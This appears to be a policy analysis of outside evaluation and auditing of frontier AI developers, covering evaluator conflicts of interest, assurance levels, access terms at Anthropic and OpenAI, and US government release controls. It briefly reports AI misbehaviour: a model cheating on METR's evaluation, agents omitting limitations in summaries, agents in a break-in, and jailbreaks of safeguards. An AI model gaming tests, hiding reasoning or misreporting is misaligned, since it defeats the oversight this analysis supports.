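METR's past work also shows its dependence on access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's model evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. A reviewer can criticise the developer of an open-weight model without worrying about losing access to the next one, but has this independence only after the weights are public.

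In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research explains that it generally asks for a fair market fee because it believes evaluators should be paid properly. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer cannot work on that developer's evaluation.

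Refusing fees may not be safer than charging them. Apollo has a reason to want repeat business, but METR also has a reason to protect its access and free computing. In Gujarat, very low fees were part of the problem because auditors could not afford to do the work. A reviewer that charges nothing needs enough money from elsewhere to test a model properly, and donors may have their own views about AI.

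Accenture supplies the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A damaging finding could make those tools harder to sell, so Accenture could lose money even if its evaluation fee were fixed. The two companies did not address this possible conflict in their press releases, according to NPR. There is no public evidence that it has affected Accenture's evaluations. In finance, US law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess.

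Accenture could separate the evaluators from the staff who promote Anthropic's tools, and pay the evaluators without regard to sales. Griffin and Tang's result suggests that separation within one firm may help, but it would not remove the interest of senior managers responsible for both relationships.

Developers also have a stronger bargaining position than evaluators. Only a few developers are at the frontier, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses much of its potential work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations.

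Few people are qualified to do these reviews, so personal ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. If developers excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company or had friends at one, the remaining reviewers might be independent but miss important problems. Academics and government scientists can add to the pool. Their salaries may not depend on developers, but they still need developers to give them access to unreleased models.

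### Audits and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for reform. It proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and that they assess the whole company as well as individual models. An audit would cover information security, internal use of AI and how the company makes safety decisions. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing, so the proposal itself involves a conflict of interest.

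The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly limited to the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, they verify more themselves and examine more of the company.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

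These levels would have helped readers interpret METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, which depended heavily on the company's own answers. With a standard label, readers could see such limits without working through the methods. OpenAI's newer embedded assessments, with deeper internal access, seem closer to AAL-2.

A high assurance level cannot by itself make an auditor impartial. The auditors in Gujarat could visit the plants and measure the pollution directly, and they still filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate safeguards for independence:

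- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

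The oversight body would resemble the one that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for the auditors of public companies, which decides who can perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. An AI oversight body could repeat a sample of an auditor's tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could also check whether an auditor had ignored evidence, which might expose bias even in judgements that have no single correct answer.

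Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat results suggest that this work should have high priority. Disclosure and cooling-off periods leave the developer free to choose and pay its reviewer, and Gujarat's old system already had certification, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports. Developers could pay into a central fund that chooses among qualified reviewers and pays them a fixed fee, so that no single developer could reward a favourable report with another contract.

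One objection to audits is their cost, which rises with the assurance level because auditors have to check more claims themselves. If only the more careful companies take part, they pay for audits that their competitors skip, and the public remains exposed to risks from the least careful companies. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warned that the figures were far from definitive. The value of an AI audit would be much harder to estimate, since much of its benefit might come from preventing a rare disaster.

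The shortage of expertise is a bigger obstacle to random assignment. A group that studies scheming can't necessarily judge biological risk, so a fund would have to draw from a short list for each subject. Cooling-off periods would make the lists even shorter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract to specialists, and they want an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular fields. They also worry that rapid growth could lower standards and turn audits into a "checkbox exercise".

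Changing reviewers frequently would waste some of the existing expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor first has to learn about a complicated client. Longer assignments could also suit AI developers, whose training methods and internal tools take time to understand. A fund might, for example, assign a reviewer to a developer for two or three years and then replace the reviewer regardless of its findings. The developer could not offer a longer relationship in exchange for leniency, though friendships would still have time to form.

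Developers may also object to showing their secrets to outsiders they did not choose. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of the audit team inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. The board and executives could receive the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share, but this could hide problems from the auditor, since the AI agents that Xie and colleagues tested often left out important limitations when summarising evidence.

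Under random assignment, a developer might need the right to reject a reviewer on security grounds, such as an inability to protect a copy of the model. If the developer could reject reviewers for any reason, it would in effect be choosing its own again. The fund could require evidence of the security problem and then draw the replacement at random, so that the developer would gain little by rejecting a reviewer for being strict.

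## What do the agreements between AI companies and reviewers allow?

Each AI developer picks its own reviewers and negotiates terms with them, because no fund yet assigns reviewers to developers. The terms set what reviewers may see, whom they may talk to, what they may publish and whether they may tell readers that something is missing. These terms changed quickly in 2026. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish a post about GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-October, six METR staff had office space at Anthropic and could publish their findings without needing permission.

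### When developers could block publication

The first outside evaluations gave reviewers very few rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that people should not think of METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on them was informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, which METR did not consider meaningful oversight.

Developers were still using similar terms in 2026. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information. Anthropic had a veto over METR's May review of its risk report but approved the review without redactions. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract seen by Reuters that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing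 confidential information without the developer's consent.

A developer's veto can weaken a report even if the developer never uses it. A reviewer who expects the developer to object to a paragraph may leave it out of the draft, and readers can't distinguish the resulting report from one that had nothing bad to include. If the developer blocks the whole report, the public may never learn that there was a review.

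METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might intentionally cause harm. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide what non-public evidence of its own METR disclosed in the public report, but the companies had no editorial control over that report, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

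METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers know whether the missing evidence would change those conclusions, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

According to Reuters, developers worry that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals, which gives them a reason to want some control. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes technical precautions, such as allowing logins to most services only from approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to access. These precautions reduce the risk of theft, but evaluators would still remember any training methods they had learned.

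The companies and evaluators therefore discussed two stricter measures: having the developer's employees observe evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would make reviews worse. Staff would probably be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague was watching, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

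In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more open in at least some of the talks.

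### Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also includes rules for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

A full external review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

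At Anthropic, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the redaction test. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary security clearance. They now receive a version with minimal redactions.

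The definition of a highly capable model refers only to automated AI research, so a model could be very useful for making biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review, however much Anthropic redacted. The Trust can still request a review of any risk report or part of one, but that review may not be made public.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and since April it has also needed the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and know how such tests can mislead. They must also meet requirements on candour and conflicts of interest.

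The candour test is whether a reviewer has reasons to be frank instead of writing what Anthropic would like to read. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that relies entirely on repeat work from AI developers for its income, reputation and success. METR passes the test on income, since it does not take money from AI companies and, according to METR's *Updates*, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But "entirely" is a weak standard, because a firm that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI developers would have a strong reason to please them and would still not fit the example.

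Anthropic's conflict rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic defines these as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, so the rule doesn't cover ordinary friendships. The policy doesn't specify whether free use of Anthropic's models counts as a financial interest.

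Reviewers who pass these tests see almost everything in the risk report. Anthropic may withhold a passage from them to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but not merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic may also divide the report among several specialists, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but it could mean no outsider sees the whole argument.

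Reviewers must not disclose confidential details, including a model's architecture, cost and size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic also asks them to assess whether its stated reasons for redactions are good and whether the redacted material bears on any of their disagreements with the company. Readers could then learn that a reviewer's main objection depends on evidence the public can't see.

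Anthropic asks for published comments within 30 days, which may be unrealistic. METR's review of one section of the February report took nine weeks. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report came out. Reviewers would probably write better reviews with more time, but their comments would then reach the board and the Trust even later.

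About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could show that the company consulted the right people on time, but not that it made good decisions.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the CNA/Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

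Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

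This access would have helped METR with its earlier reviews. For instance, when METR assessed Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, it saw only summaries of the conversations in which some of them revised their answers. An evaluator inside the company might be able to read the original messages or ask those employees why they changed their minds.

The exclusion of model architecture could matter more than it seems, because much of the reassurance about current models comes from reading their chain of thought, and a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR could test for this, but knowing the design would make it easier to choose what to test. Someone familiar with past reviews described the general problem to Reuters, saying that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

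METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, but Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

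Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers conducting a full external review are free to publish anything that is not confidential. SecureBio's terms do not seem to meet that standard. This may not be a violation, because the policy may not have required a full review of the August report. But readers should know which terms applied before they treat a favourable report from SecureBio as equivalent to one from METR.

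Accenture works at Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic has not published detailed terms for Faculty, but said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. It isn't clear how a rule against receiving the developer's funding would apply to a commercial firm like Accenture.

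Anthropic compared METR's role to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose staff rotate and whose procedures draw on decades of experience. Krell thought six people who are also designing their own tests would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

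METR's six people can't confirm that nothing is wrong anywhere in Anthropic, but they can follow up a suspicion much further than they could from outside. The comparison with bank inspectors is also imperfect because inspectors have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work on its premises to investigate what its agents had done. They planned to spend two days there but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reviewers often discover what they need only after they start, so an agreement that fixes their access in advance may leave out the most useful evidence.

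OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered the risk that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. A ban on vetoes would not have removed that pressure.

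On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also presented these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

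Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may keep some of its most important findings from the public.

Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, which may be very useful to OpenAI but differs from checking the company on the public's behalf.

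Apollo's terms are the most fully described of the four. Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover the incentives that training gave the models, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

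Apollo may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is correct. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

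The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI influence over evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as a doubt someone raised in a meeting. Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it requests an attestation, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

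| | Anthropic's external reviews of risk reports | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What may they see? | The risk report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
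| Whom may they talk to? | No list; Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved |
| What may they publish? | Anything that is not confidential | Their findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what employees say |
| May they disclose redactions? | Yes, and Anthropic asks them to assess its own | Yes, and they may dispute them | Yes, and they may explain the effect on their conclusions |

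The agreements differ most in access to people and documents. Because embedded reviewers at either company can disclose redactions, readers should at least learn that something is missing. But this helps only with material the reviewers have seen. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. Apollo can report that it couldn't answer a question, but it may not know what the missing evidence would have shown.

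### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics objected almost immediately that this was not employee-like access. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, as well as the staff they can speak to. The company therefore has some control over individual reviewers even after choosing an organisation. Security concerns can justify such a rule, but a developer could also use it to exclude its critics.

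In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could be valuable because staff may discuss a problem there long before it appears in a formal document, if it ever does. But many messages have nothing to do with safety, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to share them all.

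Mowshowitz objected more broadly that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR are mainly studying what the models do, and Transluce is studying the tests. All of them could report good results even if the company skipped a review it had promised. Still, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step because OpenAI chose credible partners and signed voluntarily.

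OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

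This is a reasonable defence of the agreements as pilots, and the access is clearly deeper than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is a weaker defence of the promise, because Apollo's team must ask the company before messaging a colleague, which an ordinary employee usually doesn't have to do. The lack of standards doesn't explain this gap either, since Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier without any standards to follow.

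### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the four agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mowshowitz notes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI called the matter of three fired safety researchers a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking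 to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who helps an outside reviewer has to decide every day how much to share, and can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do the job well. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who would otherwise have to guess.

In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong can't be sure they are avoiding it, so their safest choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

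That would be a serious loss, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to look for. Internal documents may run to thousands of pages, and even full access to them won't reveal a worry that nobody wrote down. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. For example, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that did not show up in its test results. An outside reviewer who saw only those results would probably have approved the update.

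Employees can also catch errors in what a company tells its reviewers. For this reason, METR asked in 2025 to interview Anthropic staff who had not seen the company's written answers. Such interviews work only if those staff feel able to contradict their employer.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo must involve the company early in any conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. An unlisted employee who believes that managers have ignored a problem therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence, and after the dismissals, few are likely to take the risk. Such employees may have more to tell Apollo than the people OpenAI chose for the list.

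Balesni later recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI, in the week of the dismissals, over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers have said that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. The researchers are in dispute with the company, but they know more than most critics about how it works with evaluators.

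Anthropic has promised in writing that staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and that it will protect them from retaliation. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February, Anthropic (2026) added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

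These rules mainly concern complaints to the company or the public. None expressly protects an employee who tells METR something a manager would rather keep private, although Anthropic's encouragement to share information should help. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, which now has more than 200 signatories, calls for protection from retaliation.

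### Releases, training and internal use

Most of these agreements don't cover the decision to release a particular model. Reviewers still assess models for release mainly through separate evaluations, such as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments cover models during training and internal use. Only Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027 and due to last about eight weeks, involves release decisions.

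Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so outside reviewers usually assess models that are already in use. It publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The outside review requirement in Anthropic's policy covers the regular reports but not these analyses, although review could matter most for a new and more capable model.

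METR has more flexibility inside Anthropic because it can review the company's practices as well as its models. Under the announced terms, METR could report that Anthropic had released a model despite serious objections from its staff, and Anthropic could not veto the finding. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced terms that let a reviewer delay a release or require the developer to wait for a report. Apollo's assessment will last four months, and OpenAI may well release several models before it ends.

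## What changes when a government can hold a release back?

A private reviewer has to persuade the developer, which can release the model anyway, but a government with the power to block a release can insist on more time, more tests or a fix. In June 2026, US officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released. Two weeks later, they asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and it did.

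### Testing without a veto

CAISI relies on developers to let it test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic reached testing agreements with the US government in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done the same by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only holdout. CAISI can find serious flaws, as it did in ChatGPT Agent, but it has no authority to restrict a model.

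In the April dispute over GPT-5.5, the UK institute had broken the model's safeguards but couldn't test the final version, so OpenAI judged for itself whether the repair had worked. Transformer warned that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same with Mythos, a model with similar hacking abilities that Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations.

Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more companies through Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, but that spring the White House told it not to. Anthropic complied, although Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that officials had any legal basis for the refusal.

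On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made the arrangement more formal. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

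Even 30 days would be much longer than the few days outside reviewers often get. But the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was very useful for making biological weapons but poor at hacking might not be covered. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a serious problem, and it states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

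### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners only on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal attack, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

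Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

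On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

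The order gave no details of the security concern, and the government did not publish its evidence. Most public information about the flaw comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

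Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Officials thought Anthropic was overconfident and refused to take the problem seriously. One of them complained to Politico that the government had pleaded with the company for hours before turning to export controls.

An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This is a better argument for a delay than Amazon's report, because a government with unpatched systems might reasonably want to hold back a very capable hacking model even if the model had the best safeguards available. But the government could have made that argument before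 9 June, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

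Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff and significant computing power. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to every later model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security.

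Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists rated highly the same safeguards that the government had treated as a national security threat, and the shutdown looks more like a false alarm than the discovery of a missed flaw. CAISI and the bureau that imposed the controls are both part of the Commerce Department, but it is not publicly known whether the bureau consulted CAISI before acting.

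Anthropic could reproduce Amazon's finding, so the dispute was about how much the technique mattered rather than whether it worked. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such attacks. It scores how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale could prevent another dispute like this one, although the companies writing it have an interest in not setting the threshold for a severe attack too low.

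### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Before the launch, it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). The government would approve customers case by case but published no criteria for choosing them.

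Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he objected to "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest route to a wider release. The administration cleared GPT‑5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's own tests are much better documented than the government's. In those tests, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell below the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. METR also evaluated Sol that month but couldn't get a reliable measurement because the model cheated.

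Public accounts do not describe what government testers did during those 12 days, or any change to the model or its safeguards as a condition of the wider release. The delay may still have been useful if it gave agencies and important companies time to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers had the model, though that benefit would not appear in a system card.

The government did not need an order this time. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight, and both companies were preparing to go public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans. A credible threat can therefore influence releases that the government never formally restricts, and these cases leave very little public record.

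In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. A repost of that report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. The administration showed AI companies a draft of the framework that month, and reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

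*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to the UK institute, which found the universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so the framework had evidently not ended all such sharing.

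Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so the two articles are not independent assessments. The think tank is a prominent critic of the administration, but an unnamed source also described the system to Axios in June as "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official similarly told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

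### What laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation. But developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which can help them show that they comply with the Act, commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. A developer may skip this evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. It may also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

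The first exception could excuse many routine updates, and it depends on the developer's own comparison of the models. The second is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but developers have less reason to help increase the supply if they are excused when they can't find one. The AI Act separately allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives European officials a legal basis written for AI, whereas the Commerce Department had to adapt export controls.

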